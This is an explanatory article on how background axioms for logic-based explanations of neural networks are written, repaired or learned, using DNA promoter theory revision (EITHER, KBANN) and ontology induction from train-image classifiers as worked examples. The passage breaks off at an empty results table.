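# Learning or building the background axioms for logic-based explanations when no reliable theory exists

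## What a logic-based explanation needs, and what is missing without a theory

A logic-based explanation accounts for an AI model's output by deriving it from facts about the case and general statements about the domain. For example, this train is of type B because it is long and carries freight, and every long freight train is of type B. Each general statement is an axiom, and a set of axioms about one domain is a background theory, which older work calls a domain theory. Researchers have applied this form of explanation mainly to neural networks, whose internal states are long lists of numbers with no obvious meaning. A background theory provides the vocabulary to state a reason for a network's output, whereas a heat map only marks the parts of an image that influenced it.

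Logic-based explanations need a theory. Medicine has large ones, such as the clinical terminology SNOMED CT, but for many classification tasks nobody has written the axioms down. Where axioms do exist, some may be wrong. Researchers therefore try to repair axioms, learn them or generate them. The axioms they must produce depend on how an explanation uses its theory.

### Facts, axioms and entailment

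Much of the work uses description logics, a family of formal languages that underlie OWL, the web's standard language for ontologies. An ontology is a background theory written in a logic of concepts and relations, with a vocabulary people understand. Its TBox (terminological box) holds the general axioms, and its ABox (assertional box) holds facts about individuals. *On the Multiple Roles of Ontologies in Explainable AI* (Confalonieri and Guizzardi, 2023) gives a university example in which "every researcher is a person with a PhD title" belongs to the TBox and "Bob is a researcher" to the ABox. For an image classifier, the TBox stays the same across images, but each image has its own ABox.

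Entailment connects the two parts to a conclusion. *Rethinking Explanations* (Mahmood, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definition, which starts from interpretations. An interpretation is one way the world could be. It consists of a collection of objects and, for every concept, a set of those objects. It satisfies the axiom C ⊑ D ("every C is a D") when the set for C lies inside the set for D, and it satisfies the fact C(a) when the object named a is in the set for C. A collection of axioms and facts entails a statement when every interpretation that satisfies all of them also satisfies the statement. One counterexample, however odd, therefore defeats an entailment. Leaving a fact out also does not make it false, so an ABox with no information about whether a train carries passengers leaves both possibilities open.

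A justification is a smallest set of axioms and facts from which the output follows. Let O contain the whole theory and all the facts, let φ be the output, and write ⊨ for "entails". A subset J of O is a justification for φ when

- J ⊨ φ, and
- no proper subset J′ of J has J′ ⊨ φ.

*Axiom Pinpointing* (2020) describes one way to find a justification, which is to go through the statements one at a time and discard each one if the remaining statements still entail φ. The statements left at the end form a justification. *On the Eve of True Explainability for OWL Ontologies* (2022) notes that a single entailment can have exponentially many justifications in the worst case. A justification lists only the premises, so it lacks the intermediate steps that a proof would include.

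### One train, explained

A small example comes from de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite (2021), in *Aligning Artificial Neural Networks and Ontologies towards Explainable AI*. They trained three neural networks on synthetic pictures of trains, one network for each of three train types. To obtain facts about a picture they used mapping networks, small classifiers that read from the main network's activations whether a human-defined concept is present. For a picture named i1 the main network answered "type B", which was correct, and the mapping networks supplied three facts:

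- LongTrain(i1)
- FreightTrain(i1)
- ¬PassengerTrain(i1), where ¬ means "not"

The ontology contains these two axioms, in which ≡ means "is the same as", ⊓ means "and", and ⊔ means "or":

- LongFreightTrain ≡ LongTrain ⊓ FreightTrain
- TypeB ≡ PassengerTrain ⊔ LongFreightTrain

Since i1 is a long train and a freight train, it is a long freight train by the first axiom. By the second axiom, every long freight train is a type B train, so TypeB(i1) follows. The justification consists of both axioms and the first two facts. The justification omits the fact that i1 is not a passenger train, because the conclusion follows without it.

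All four are necessary. Without LongTrain(i1), the picture might show a short freight train, which need not be of type B. Without FreightTrain(i1), it might show a long train that is not a freight train, which need not be of type B either. Removing either of the two axioms causes a different kind of problem.

### When an axiom is missing or false

Suppose nobody had written the first axiom. The network still correctly outputs "type B", and the mapping networks still detect a long train with freight. But the remaining statements do not entail TypeB(i1), because they all hold in an interpretation where the set for LongFreightTrain is empty and i1 is long, carries freight, and is not of type B. If the full set of statements does not entail TypeB(i1), no subset does either, so there is no justification.

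When a theory does not entail an expected conclusion, the standard remedy in logic is abduction, which looks for facts that would make the conclusion follow. Mahmood and colleagues illustrate it with a hiring ontology in which qualified AI experts get the job and anyone who publishes in an AI field is an AI expert. Bob is qualified but publishes in pure mathematics, so the ontology does not entail that he is hired. One abductive answer is that he would have been hired if he had published in machine learning. This is informative because the axioms are in place and only a fact about Bob is missing. On the damaged train theory, abduction can return TypeB(i1), which assumes what it was meant to explain, or LongFreightTrain(i1), which accounts for one picture but leaves the next long freight train unexplained. *Abduction and Argumentation for Explainable Machine Learning* (Kakas and Michael, 2020)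 defines abduction relative to a theory that models the domain, so it presupposes the theory that is missing here.

A false axiom is worse in one respect, because the explanation does not fail. If the first axiom were LongFreightTrain ≡ LongTrain, so that any long train counted as a long freight train, TypeB(i1) would follow from LongTrain(i1), the false axiom, and the axiom for type B. This meets the definition of a justification above, its conclusion is true, and it is shorter than the correct justification. A reader would conclude from it that length alone makes a train type B, and nothing about i1 would correct that impression. A train of three empty wagons would show that this is wrong. The ontology counts any train with three or more wagons as long, so the altered theory puts this train in type B, but the dataset's definitions make it an empty train of type A and not of type B.

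Some false axioms are easier to catch. If we add "no freight train is long" to the original theory, the new axiom contradicts the facts about i1. No interpretation then satisfies the theory and facts together, so by the definition of entailment they entail every statement, including TypeB(i1) and its negation. The two facts and the new axiom form a "justification" for either answer. A consistency check exposes this kind of error, but it doesn't expose the axiom that identifies long freight trains with long trains, which requires knowledge of trains or more examples of them to detect.

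### Learning axioms from examples

If nobody can supply the axioms, examples might. Theory induction is the search for axioms that, with known facts, entail the positive examples and none of the negative ones. The field that studies it is inductive logic programming, which Cropper and Dumančić (2020) survey in *Inductive Logic Programming At 30*. Given background facts BK, a set Pos of positive examples and a set Neg of negative ones, the task is to find a theory H such that

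- BK ∪ H ⊨ e for every e in Pos, and
- BK ∪ H ⊭ e for every e in Neg.

When the data are noisy, systems try to cover as many positive examples and as few negative ones as possible. Unlike the description logics above, most of these systems also use a closed-world assumption, which treats anything not stated or derivable as false. The user therefore doesn't have to list every fact that does not hold.

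The definition asks for a theory that fits, and many may. The standard classroom illustration is a four-row table that Mitchell uses in the slides for his textbook *Machine Learning*, about the days on which someone enjoys sport:

| Day | Sky | Temperature | Humidity | Wind | Water | Forecast | Enjoys sport |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sunny | Warm | Normal | Strong | Warm | Same | Yes |
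| 2 | Sunny | Warm | High | Strong | Warm | Same | Yes |
| 3 | Rainy | Cold | High | Strong | Warm | Change | No |
| 4 | Sunny | Warm | High | Strong | Cool | Change | Yes |

The weather entries are BK, days 1, 2 and 4 are Pos, and day 3 is Neg. Consider only theories that consist of one rule listing required conditions. A condition can appear in the rule only if all three positive days meet it, which leaves sunny sky, warm temperature and strong wind. To exclude day 3, which was windy too, the rule must require sun or warmth or both. Six rules pass:

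- sunny
- warm
- sunny and warm
- sunny and windy
- warm and windy
- sunny, warm and windy

All six agree on every row of the table. On a sunny, warm day with a light wind they split three against three.

The number six depends on allowing only one kind of rule. With two values in each of the six weather columns, there are 64 kinds of day, and the table labels four of them. An unrestricted theory can assign yes or no to each of the other 60, so 2⁶⁰ theories fit the table, about a billion billion. Every learning system must therefore restrict the forms of theory it considers. This restriction is called the language bias, and Cropper and Dumančić describe choosing it as a major challenge.

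A preference for simplicity narrows the hypotheses further. *Honey, I shrunk the hypothesis space (through logical preprocessing)* (2025) uses a typical ordering, which ranks hypotheses by fewest misclassified examples and then by fewest conditions. On the sport table, "sunny" and "warm" still tie because each makes no errors and uses one condition. The four days in the table can't break the tie, but adding a cold sunny day or a warm rainy one would.

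Choosing the simplest theory can also go wrong. In a competition text that Srinivasan (1994) circulated, the task was to tell eastbound from westbound trains in a set of ten drawings, a predecessor of the train pictures above. One reader's theory was that a train with a short closed car goes east and any other goes west. Another was that a train goes west if it has two cars or a car with a corrugated roof, and otherwise east. Both sort all ten correctly, using entirely different features. The text's advice for such cases is to "take the simplest and hope for the best". *On the Rails*, which gives the competition's results, reports that when the first theory was tested on ten more trains, it placed the five westbound ones correctly but got two eastbound ones wrong. Four entrants fixed it by adding an exception for trains with four cars and a single circular load. The amended rule fits all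 twenty trains, but it looks tailored to them and could well fail on others. Kakas and Michael trace the general problem back to Hume. No run of white beans from a bag guarantees that the next will be white, so a learned axiom is better read as a default than as a law.

### True of the world, or true of the model

The definition of theory induction does not specify where the labels come from. The induced axioms are claims about trains if the labels are the trains' true classes, but claims about a neural network if the labels are that network's answers. An axiom can be right about the trains and wrong about the network, or the reverse, so two separate measures are used. Accuracy is the share of inputs on which a theory or model gives the true answer. Fidelity is the share of inputs on which a theory gives the same answer as the model it describes.

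The train pictures show how an axiom's accuracy can differ from its fidelity to the network. In the ontology, whether a train is long has no bearing on whether it is of type C, yet De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite found that a mapping network could read LongTrain from the activations of the network trained to recognise type C. They attribute this to a bias in the dataset, where most type C trains are long. Being able to read a concept from the activations does not establish that the network relies on it. But suppose a network did rely on length, and that 50 of 100 test pictures show type C trains, 45 of them long. The network accepts those 45, rejects the five short ones, and classifies the other 50 pictures correctly. The true definition of type C then has an accuracy of 100% and a fidelity of 95%. Adding the requirement that the train be long makes the definition false, with an accuracy of 95%,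 but raises its fidelity to 100%. Someone who wants to know what kind of train is in the picture needs the true definition, but an auditor checking the network for bias needs the false one, because a justification built on the correct ontology would hide the network's reliance on length.

When a network is highly accurate, it is hard to tell whether a theory matches the network or just the truth. A theory and a model can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement is at most the sum of their error rates. The three train networks were right on about 99% of test pictures, so a fully correct ontology would reach a fidelity of about 99% to any of them, even if its author had never looked at a network. The informative pictures are the remaining 1%, where the network is wrong. This is a good reason to score a theory against both the true labels and the network's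 answers, as *Logic Based Explanations for Neural Networks* (Leite, de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) does.

Even perfect fidelity means only that two procedures give the same answer on every input. They can still reach those answers in different ways, much as one can describe the same curve in Cartesian or polar coordinates. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite make this comparison and acknowledge that their justifications are plausible accounts of how a network might have reached its output, not necessarily of how it did.

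### Where axioms can come from

One way to get axioms is to correct an old theory written by experts. Such a theory may be true of the domain, but it has no claim to be faithful to a particular model, because the experts were not describing one. Axioms can also be learned from labelled examples, and they describe the domain if people supplied the labels or the model if the model did. Another source is the network's own activations. *Looking Inside the Black-Box* (Ferreira, de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) uses mapping networks to read concepts from the activations, induces a theory from those concepts, and presents evidence that the theory is faithful to what the network has learned. If the activations are unavailable, one can query the model and generalise from its answers, which are evidence about the model's behaviour and only indirectly about the world. Finally, a language model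 can write fluent, plausible axioms for almost any domain, but their fluency is not evidence that they are true or that the classifier under study follows them.

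## Repairing a wrong theory of DNA promoters

In the 1980s some machine-learning researchers used background theories to learn from a single example. In their approach, explanation-based learning, the learner first proves from the theory that the example belongs to a class, then keeps only the features the proof used. *Explanation-Based Generalization* (Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli, 1986) illustrates this with the question of when one object can safely go on top of another.

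Their example is a red box with a volume of 1 and a density of 0.1, sitting on a blue end table. According to the theory, an object is safe to stack on anything heavier than itself, weight is volume times density, and an end table weighs 5 by default. The box weighs 0.1, which is less than 5, so it is safe to stack on the table. The proof never uses the colours, so the method drops them. It then replaces the box's particular numbers with variables and works out when each step of the proof would still hold. This produces a new rule that any object whose volume times density is below 5 can safely go on an end table.

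One example is enough here because the theory already determines which features matter. This also means the new rule can be no better than the theory. If end tables actually weigh 0.05, the proof still succeeds, but the rule is false.

### Imperfect theories

Mitchell and colleagues call this the imperfect theory problem and consider it unrealistic to expect a strong theory for most real tasks. Some theories are incomplete. Economics doesn't entail that a particular share will double in price within a year, although it does suggest that the company's cash matters more than its president's middle initial. Others are intractable, meaning that the answer follows from the theory but nobody can compute the proof. The rules of chess determine whether an opening move leads to a win, but working that out from the rules is infeasible. A theory can also be inconsistent. If someone measures the volume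 and density of an end table and their product isn't 5, the stacking theory gives the table two weights, 5 and the product.

An incorrect theory yields proofs of false conclusions. *Explanation-Based Learning* (DeJong and Mooney, 1986) discusses a theory that defines a cup as a stable, liftable, open vessel and counts a light object with a handle as liftable. Under this theory, a small pail with a suitcase handle arching over the top is a cup, although a hand on the handle gets in the way of drinking. Requiring that one can drink from a cup does not solve the problem, because one can lift the pail and drink from it, just not at the same time. DeJong and Mooney propose checking the proof that wrongly made the pail a cup, since the fault must lie there and the rest of the theory need not be searched. In 1986 they knew of no system that did this. Researchers later called the task theory revision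 and tested many of their methods on one small problem from molecular biology.

### The promoter rules

A promoter is a short stretch of DNA just before a gene, where the protein RNA polymerase binds. Harley, Reynolds and Noordewier (1990), in *Molecular Biology (Promoter Gene Sequences)*, supply 106 sequences for recognising promoters in the bacterium *E. coli*. Each sequence consists of 57 nucleotides, each of which is A, C, G or T. Biologists number the nucleotides from the point where the cell starts to copy the gene, so a sequence runs from position −50 to position +7, with no position zero. Half of the sequences are promoters. The other 53 come from a longer piece of viral DNA that RNA polymerase does not bind, so biologists believe it contains no promoters.

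Noordewier also wrote a theory, which he took from the biological literature. Towell and Shavlik (1994), in *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*, print it in full, and its structure is simple:

- A sequence is a promoter if it has a contact region and the right conformation.
- It has a contact region if it has a minus-35 region and a minus-10 region, the two sites where the polymerase binds.
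- It has a minus-35 region if it matches any of four patterns, such as TTGAC starting at position −36.
- It has a minus-10 region if it matches any of four others, such as TA\*\*\*T starting at −12, where \* stands for any nucleotide.
- It has the right conformation if it matches any of a further four, such as AA\*\*A starting at −45. These patterns are meant to capture the twist of the DNA helix that lines up the two binding sites.

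The theory classified none of the 106 sequences as promoters. Since 53 of them were promoters, its accuracy was 50%.

The patterns are too strict because biologists derive them as consensus sequences, which list the most common nucleotide at each position, and none of these nucleotides occurs in every promoter. In *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik (1993) put the probability of each nucleotide in TA\*\*\*T at about 0.85. If the three were independent, only 0.85³, or about 61%, of promoters would contain all of them, and a sequence must also match a minus-35 pattern and a conformation pattern.

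No promoter in the data therefore has a justification. The rules give sufficient conditions for being a promoter, and no sequence meets them, so the data do not contradict the rules. The rules still fail as a classifier because, under the closed-world assumption, an unproved promoter counts as a non-promoter. A repaired theory has to accept the promoters while still rejecting the other 53 sequences.

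### EITHER: editing the rules directly

Mooney later built such a repair system, EITHER, with Dirk Ourston. When the theory wrongly accepts an example, EITHER uses deduction to find every proof that led to the acceptance. Each of those proofs must contain a fault, so the repair has to break all of them. When the theory wrongly rejects an example, there is no proof to inspect, so EITHER uses abduction to find the conditions that a proof lacks. A condition that blocks the proofs of many wrongly rejected examples is a good candidate for repair.

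EITHER selects a small set of changes to the suspects that would correct all the mistakes. It first tries deleting the suspect conditions or rules. If a deletion corrects some examples but causes errors on others, EITHER turns to induction and uses ID3, a decision-tree learner, to look for new conditions that separate the positive examples from the negative ones.

Since the promoter theory accepts nothing, all its initial mistakes are rejections, and the search for faults begins with abduction. Ortega's *On the Informativeness of the DNA Promoter Sequences Domain Theory* finds that conformation is the sole obstacle for only four of the 53 promoters. The other 49 also fail to match the contact patterns, so the theory would still reject them if the conformation condition were deleted. EITHER did remove the conformation rules, a change that Ortega reports a domain expert supported. But EITHER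 also had to alter the contact patterns, and it could not easily express a rule that requires most of a pattern instead of all of it.

### KBANN: turning the rules into a network

Towell and Shavlik's system, KBANN (Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks), translates the theory into a neural network and trains the network on examples. A separate program then turns the trained network back into rules. Each possible nucleotide at each position becomes an input unit, intermediate conclusions such as "minus-35" become hidden units, and "promoter" becomes the output unit.

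A unit adds up its weighted inputs, subtracts a number called its bias, and passes the result x through the function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which gives an activation between 0 and 1. For a rule with P positive conditions, KBANN sets

- the weight from each positive condition to ω,
- the weight from each negated condition to −ω, and
- the bias to (P − ½)ω.

Towell and Shavlik found that ω = 4 works well. The pattern TTGAC has five conditions, so its bias is 4.5 × 4 = 18. The unit then behaves like this:

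| Matching nucleotides | Weighted input | Input minus bias | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 16 | −2 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 12 | −6 | 0.002 |

The unit is active only for a complete match, as the rule requires. To combine the four minus-35 patterns, KBANN gives each pattern its own unit and connects all four to another unit with weights of 4 and a bias of 2, so one match is enough to activate it. If the nucleotides were connected directly to a single unit, partial matches to different patterns could together activate it even when no pattern matched completely.

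KBANN then adds links with weights near zero, which let the network learn about positions that the rules leave out. Finally, it trains the network by backpropagation, the standard method of adjusting weights and biases in small steps to reduce errors on the examples. Small steps suit this problem because changing one number can loosen a rule. If training lowers the bias of the TTGAC unit from 18 to 14, four matching nucleotides give 16 − 14 = 2 and an activation of 0.88, so the unit now activates when at least four of the five nucleotides match. More generally, a bias of (M − ½)ω turns a rule with N positive conditions into "at least M of these N".

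### Errors with and without a theory

To compare learners on so few sequences, researchers trained each one on 105 and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for every sequence. Harley and colleagues list the errors:

| Method | Errors out of 106 |
|---|---|
| KBANN | 4 |
| Ordinary neural network | 8 |
| Pattern matching from the biological literature | 12 |
| Nearest neighbour | 13 |
| ID3 | 19 |

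The ordinary network, nearest neighbour and ID3 learned without a theory, while the pattern matching was a biologist's hand-refined method that involved no learning. KBANN started from rules that recognised no promoters, yet it made half as many errors as the best learner without a theory, a difference of only four sequences on this dataset.

The theory helped most when examples were scarce. Towell and Shavlik found that, with small training sets, KBANN's error rate was about 20 percentage points lower than an ordinary network's. They also used 3,190 sequences to test it on a second DNA task, recognising the splice junctions where a cell cuts out surplus DNA. KBANN had a similar lead there with small training sets, but with the largest its error rate was about two points higher than the ordinary network's. They suggest that the theory may have kept the network from reaching a better solution.

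Towell and Shavlik also compared KBANN with EITHER on the promoters, using the results published by EITHER's developers. KBANN's error rate was consistently at least 5 points lower. Part of the gap comes from the underlying learners, since backpropagation does better than ID3 on these sequences. But KBANN improved on plain backpropagation by a larger proportion than EITHER improved on ID3, so it made better use of the theory.

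In another experiment, they deliberately damaged the theory. When they added one irrelevant condition for every two genuine ones, the trained network still beat an ordinary one. Adding randomly generated rules made little difference. Reversing 30% of the conditions, so that a required nucleotide became a forbidden one, made KBANN worse than a network with no theory. Tolerating irrelevant conditions is useful in a classifier, but it makes a low error rate weak evidence for any particular axiom.

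### Reading the rules back

The trained promoter network had about 3,000 links, which is no explanation. One way to extract rules is to search each unit for every combination of inputs that would activate it. When Towell and Shavlik tried a limited version of this search, they got 322 rules with 1,582 conditions between them. Many of these rules were variations on a shorter one, such as "any three of these four". Their M-of-N method looks for the shorter rules directly:

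1. Group the links into each unit by similar weight.
2. Give every link in a group the group's average weight.
3. Delete groups that do not affect whether the unit is active.
4. Retrain the biases, holding the weights fixed.
5. Write each unit as a rule with weighted conditions and a threshold.
6. Simplify the rule to "M of these N" where possible.

In one of their examples, a unit has three links with an average weight of 6.1 and four with an average of 1.1. Suppose its bias is 11. Two heavy links total 12.2, which is enough to activate the unit without any light ones. One heavy link and all four light ones total only 10.5, which isn't enough. The light links therefore never affect the result, and the rule is that at least two of the three heavy links must be active.

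The method produced nine rules for promoters. One of the original minus-35 patterns required all six nucleotides of CTTGAC, starting at −37. The rule that replaced it requires any three of C at −37, T at −35, G at −34, A at −33 and C at −32. Another original pattern, TTG\*CA, did not change. Some of the new rules are harder to read because they keep numerical weights, but their error rate on unseen sequences was not significantly different from the network's.

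These rules use the names that units had before training, such as "minus-35", on the assumption that training did not change what the units detect. Towell and Shavlik inspected their networks and found that the meanings usually stayed the same. The extracted minus-10 rules support this finding, since every condition in them concerns a position between −14 and −7.

It is less clear whether the rules describe the network. On the splice-junction training examples, they gave the network's answer 93% of the time overall, 95% where the network was right and only 31% where it was wrong. For promoters, Towell and Shavlik print an overall agreement of 99%, with 98% where the network was right and 10% where it was wrong. These three figures cannot all be correct, because an overall rate must lie between the rates for its two parts, but they also show a steep drop. Towell and Shavlik suggest that extraction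 removes weak links that had fitted chance patterns in the training data. If so, extraction makes the rules a better theory of DNA but less useful for explaining the network's mistakes, because the rules usually classify those sequences correctly.

### Which rule was at fault?

EITHER dropped the conformation rules, and KBANN's network learned to ignore them. Towell and Shavlik took this as evidence that nucleotides outside the two contact regions matter less than the conformation hypothesis implies. Ortega's note makes it possible to see how much of the theory's failure those rules explain. He used no learning at all. He deleted the conformation condition and then allowed a fixed number of mismatches in every contact pattern:

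| Theory | Promoters missed | Non-promoters accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 53 | 0 | 50.0% |
| Conformation deleted | 49 | 0 | 53.8% |
| Also one mismatch allowed | 28 | 0 | 73.6% |
| Also two mismatches allowed | 6 | 1 | 93.4% |
| Also three mismatches allowed | 0 | 16 | 84.9% |
| Also four mismatches allowed | 0 | 44 | 58.5% |

Deleting the supposedly faulty condition gains four sequences, and allowing two mismatches gains another 42. Most of the trouble therefore came from requiring exact matches in all the contact patterns rather than from any one rule.

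These accuracies come from the same 106 sequences that Ortega used to choose the number of mismatches. But when he chose it on 85 sequences and tested on 21 others, the average accuracy was still 92.5%. He gives about 93% as the typical result for systems that combine this theory with learning, so on this benchmark, choosing only the number of mismatches works about as well as an elaborate repair system.

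Ortega also let each of the eight contact patterns have its own threshold and tried all 388,800 combinations. Twelve tied for the highest score, classifying 103 of the 106 sequences correctly, and 5,148 scored at least 93.4%. The number of distinct theories is probably smaller, because some of the patterns overlap. For instance, if three matches in TTGAC are enough, it makes no difference whether TTGACA needs four, five or six, since any of these guarantees at least three in TTGAC. Even so, someone who wants to know which nucleotides a promoter needs would get different answers from theories with the same score.

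The labels record only whether a whole sequence is a promoter, not whether it has a minus-35 region or the right conformation. When the theory misses a promoter, any of its three parts could therefore be at fault. Ortega's search doesn't show that the conformation condition had to be removed, because he deleted it before the search began, and a looser version might have done no harm.

Towell and Shavlik tested whether their method could recover a known theory, using two artificial problems with only 432 possible cases. They corrupted the correct rules, trained a network on a growing share of the cases, and extracted rules until these classified all 432 correctly. On the first problem, they recovered the original rules after four of five kinds of corruption. On the second, the network could not learn even its training examples after seven of the fifteen corruptions, but the rules extracted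 after the other eight were correct. Nobody can check a promoter theory against every possible case, because there are 4⁵⁷, or about 2 × 10³⁴, possible sequences of 57 nucleotides.

OpenML, a site for sharing machine-learning data, now hosts the dataset without its theory, as an ordinary classification table credited to Harley, Reynolds and colleagues (2014). A good score on this version is therefore no evidence that a learner can repair axioms.

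### What biologists make of the rules

The M-of-N form makes biological sense. RNA polymerase can bond with the DNA at several sites, and Towell and Shavlik point out that a promoter may work whenever enough of these bonds form. Their rules also resemble the weight matrices biologists already used, in which each nucleotide adds to or subtracts from a score. Later models based on binding energy are closer to such a score than to a list of exact patterns.

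Later findings have cast doubt on the particular axioms. Part of the polymerase can bind to DNA upstream of the two contact regions and stabilise the complex, so that upstream region does matter in some promoters, and the conformation rules may have described it poorly. Biologists have also found that recognition of the minus-10 region alone can be enough, but KBANN's extracted theory still requires both a minus-10 and a minus-35 region. Training loosened the patterns inside that axiom but kept the axiom, and the 53 promoters provided little evidence against it.

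## Inducing an ontology from a network that classifies trains

KBANN began with an expert's rules, and the rules it produced kept the expert's vocabulary. But a network that learns from pictures alone has no units labelled with human concepts. Researchers at NOVA University Lisbon have developed a way to extract such concepts from the network and then induce axioms that connect them to its output. They tested it on the train pictures, for which they already had a correct ontology, so they could withhold the ontology from the learner and compare the induced axioms with it afterwards.

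### The pictures and the written ontology

The XTRAINS dataset, described in *Explainable Abstract Trains Dataset* (de Sousa Ribeiro, Krippahl and Leite, 2020), contains 500,000 computer-generated images. Each image shows a line drawing of one train, with one to four wagons, over a fragment of a photograph. The generator varies the wagons' length, walls, roofs, wheels and contents, tilts the train by up to 30 degrees, and leaves out up to 10% of its pixels as noise. Circles inside a wagon represent passengers and other shapes represent freight. A reinforced car has two lines for each side wall instead of one.

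The ontology defines the three types of train from these parts:

| Type | Kind of train | What it must have |
|---|---|---|
| A | War train | A reinforced car and a passenger car |
| A | Empty train | Only empty wagons |
| B | Passenger train | A long passenger car, or at least two passenger cars |
| B | Long freight train | At least two freight wagons, and either two long wagons or three wagons of any length |
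| C | Rural train | An empty wagon, a loaded wagon and no long wagon |
| C | Mixed train | An empty wagon, a passenger car and a freight wagon |

A train can belong to more than one type. For example, a train with two reinforced passenger cars is both a war train and a passenger train, and so both type A and type B. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite trained three main networks, one for each type, with different convolutional architectures and only yes-or-no outputs. They trained each network on 25,000 images, and each reached about 99% accuracy on 10,000 others. The training data included only the type labels, with no axioms and no labels such as "war train".

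### Reading concepts from activations

In the 2021 experiments, each mapping network took in about 10,500 numbers per picture from the main network's dense layers, the fully connected layers near its output. Some mapping networks were a single neuron, and the others had three layers of ten, five and one neurons. Training a mapping network leaves the main network unchanged, so the method works on a network that is already in use.

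Someone has to label pictures with each concept. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite used 800 labelled pictures to train each mapping network, 200 to select the best version and 1,000 to test it. They tried 11 concepts on all three main networks and expected to read some more easily than others. They call a concept relevant to a type if, in some situation, learning that the concept applies lets one conclude that the train is of that type when one could not do so before. For example, "freight train" is relevant to type B because, once we know that a train is long, learning that it is a freight train lets us conclude that it is type B. The mapping networks generally read the relevant concepts most accurately. They could not read "has an open-roofed car", which is relevant to none of the types, from any of the three main networks.

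De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite also trained convolutional networks to recognise the same concepts directly from the pictures. The mapping networks were usually more accurate, especially with few labelled examples, because the main network had already largely turned the pixels into something close to the concept.

To check that the mapping networks responded to the right part of a picture, de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite moved a grey square across it and recorded where the answer changed. On a picture with two freight wagons, the mapping network for "freight train" changed its answer when the square covered either wagon, as it should, since a freight train needs two. They inspected 1,200 such maps and could make sense of 94% of them. This is their own visual judgement, but it reduces the likelihood that the mapping networks had only found accidental patterns among thousands of activations.

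### Input Reduce

Most of those 10,500 activations turn out to be unnecessary. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite designed a search procedure, Input Reduce, to find a small set that is enough to read a given concept:

1. Take all the activations in the layer nearest the output.
2. Train a mapping network on them and measure its accuracy on the validation pictures.
3. Rank the activations by importance, discard the lowest 20% and train again.
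4. Repeat until several rounds have passed without improvement, then move back one layer and add its activations to the best set so far.
5. Stop when a layer brings no improvement or there are no layers left.

An improvement means either higher accuracy or the same accuracy with fewer activations. The procedure isn't guaranteed to find the best set, but on average it kept only 5% of the activations with similar accuracy.

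The results varied greatly between concepts. Two activations in network A were enough to recognise an empty train with 99.4% accuracy. For war trains, using only four activations raised the accuracy from 97.2% to 99.3%, presumably because the mapping network had fewer irrelevant inputs to fit by chance. Recognising a passenger train from network B still took 1,107 activations, with only 94.3% accuracy. Network A therefore comes close to having a dedicated signal for each of the two kinds of type A train, while the information about passenger trains in network B is more spread out.

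### Justifications from the written ontology

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite then combined the mapping networks' answers with the written ontology, as in the example of picture i1. For each main network they looked for justifications on 1,000 pictures of the type it recognises:

| Main network | All justifications correct | Some correct | None correct | No justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85.5% | 14.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
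| B | 94.2% | 2.1% | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| C | 90.6% | 8.9% | 0.1% | 0.4% |

One picture can have several justifications. For instance, a faulty mapping network might also classify a war train with two passenger cars as an empty train, which would add a wrong justification for type A to the right one.

A justification counts as correct here if every concept in it matches the picture's labels. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how the main network reached its answer. A mapping network can even score worse for reading the main network accurately. Suppose the main network mistakes a badly drawn circle for a hexagon, and the mapping network accordingly outputs freight. That output is right about the main network, but it is scored as an error because it doesn't match the picture's labels, just as if the mapping network had misread the main network.

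### Removing the ontology

All of this relied on axioms that the researchers had written themselves. Ferreira and colleagues replaced them with induced ones, an idea that Ferreira (2022), in *Extracting Ontologies From Neural Networks*, also developed as a master's dissertation. The method has five steps:

1. Choose concepts that might matter and train a mapping network for each one.
2. Keep only the concepts that the mapping networks read with at least 90% accuracy.
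3. Run a set of pictures through the main network and the mapping networks. Whenever a mapping network detects a concept in a picture p, record a fact such as LongTrain(p).
4. Record the main network's answers as examples. If it answers "type B" for p, TypeB(p) is a positive example, and otherwise it is a negative one.
5. Induce a definition of the type from these facts and examples.

Because the aim is to describe the network, a picture that network B wrongly accepts is still a positive example.

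For step 5, Ferreira and colleagues used DL-Learner, a program that induces definitions in description logic. Its search typically starts from ⊤, the concept that covers everything, and tries increasingly specific definitions, scoring each by how well it separates positive from negative examples. The researchers chose an algorithm biased toward short definitions. The facts list only the concepts a mapping network has detected, so a definition containing "not an empty train" can work only if DL-Learner treats a missing fact as false.

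They trained each mapping network on 800 pictures, induced the theory from 3,000 and tested it on 1,000. The same 11 concepts as in 2021 were available:

- seven kinds of train: empty, freight, long, mixed, passenger, rural and war
- four features of wagons: having a freight wagon, a long wagon, an open-roofed car or a reinforced car

Over 20 runs, these were the most frequent definitions:

| Type | Written definition | Induced definition |
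|---|---|---|
| A | WarTrain ⊔ EmptyTrain | WarTrain ⊔ EmptyTrain |
| B | PassengerTrain ⊔ LongFreightTrain | (FreightTrain ⊓ LongTrain) ⊔ (PassengerTrain ⊓ ¬EmptyTrain) |
| C | RuralTrain ⊔ MixedTrain | MixedTrain ⊔ RuralTrain |

The induced definitions of types A and C match the written ones. For type B, DL-Learner had no concept "long freight train" available, so it built one from "freight train" and "long train". Its definition also requires passenger trains not to be empty. This condition is redundant for the actual pictures, because every passenger train in the dataset carries passengers. But the ontology states only that certain trains are passenger trains, not that these are the only ones, so it doesn't rule out an empty passenger train. The induced definition is therefore logically slightly narrower than the written one.

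A learner that prefers short definitions should not add a redundant condition, so the facts probably contain errors. If the mapping network for passenger trains sometimes responds to an empty train, requiring the train not to be empty removes some of those mistakes. The condition would then describe a weakness of the mapping network, but a reader could easily mistake it for a fact about trains or about network B.

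### Two scores for one theory

Ferreira and colleagues scored the theories in two ways. One score applies the theory to the mapping networks' facts and compares the result with the main network's answers, so it measures fidelity. The other applies the same theory to the dataset's concept labels and compares the result with the true types. They call this a fidelity score as well, but it measures whether the theory is accurate about trains. Leite and colleagues give these averages over 20 runs, with the spread between runs after the ± sign:

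| Main network | Agreement with the network | Agreement with the true types |
|---|---|---|
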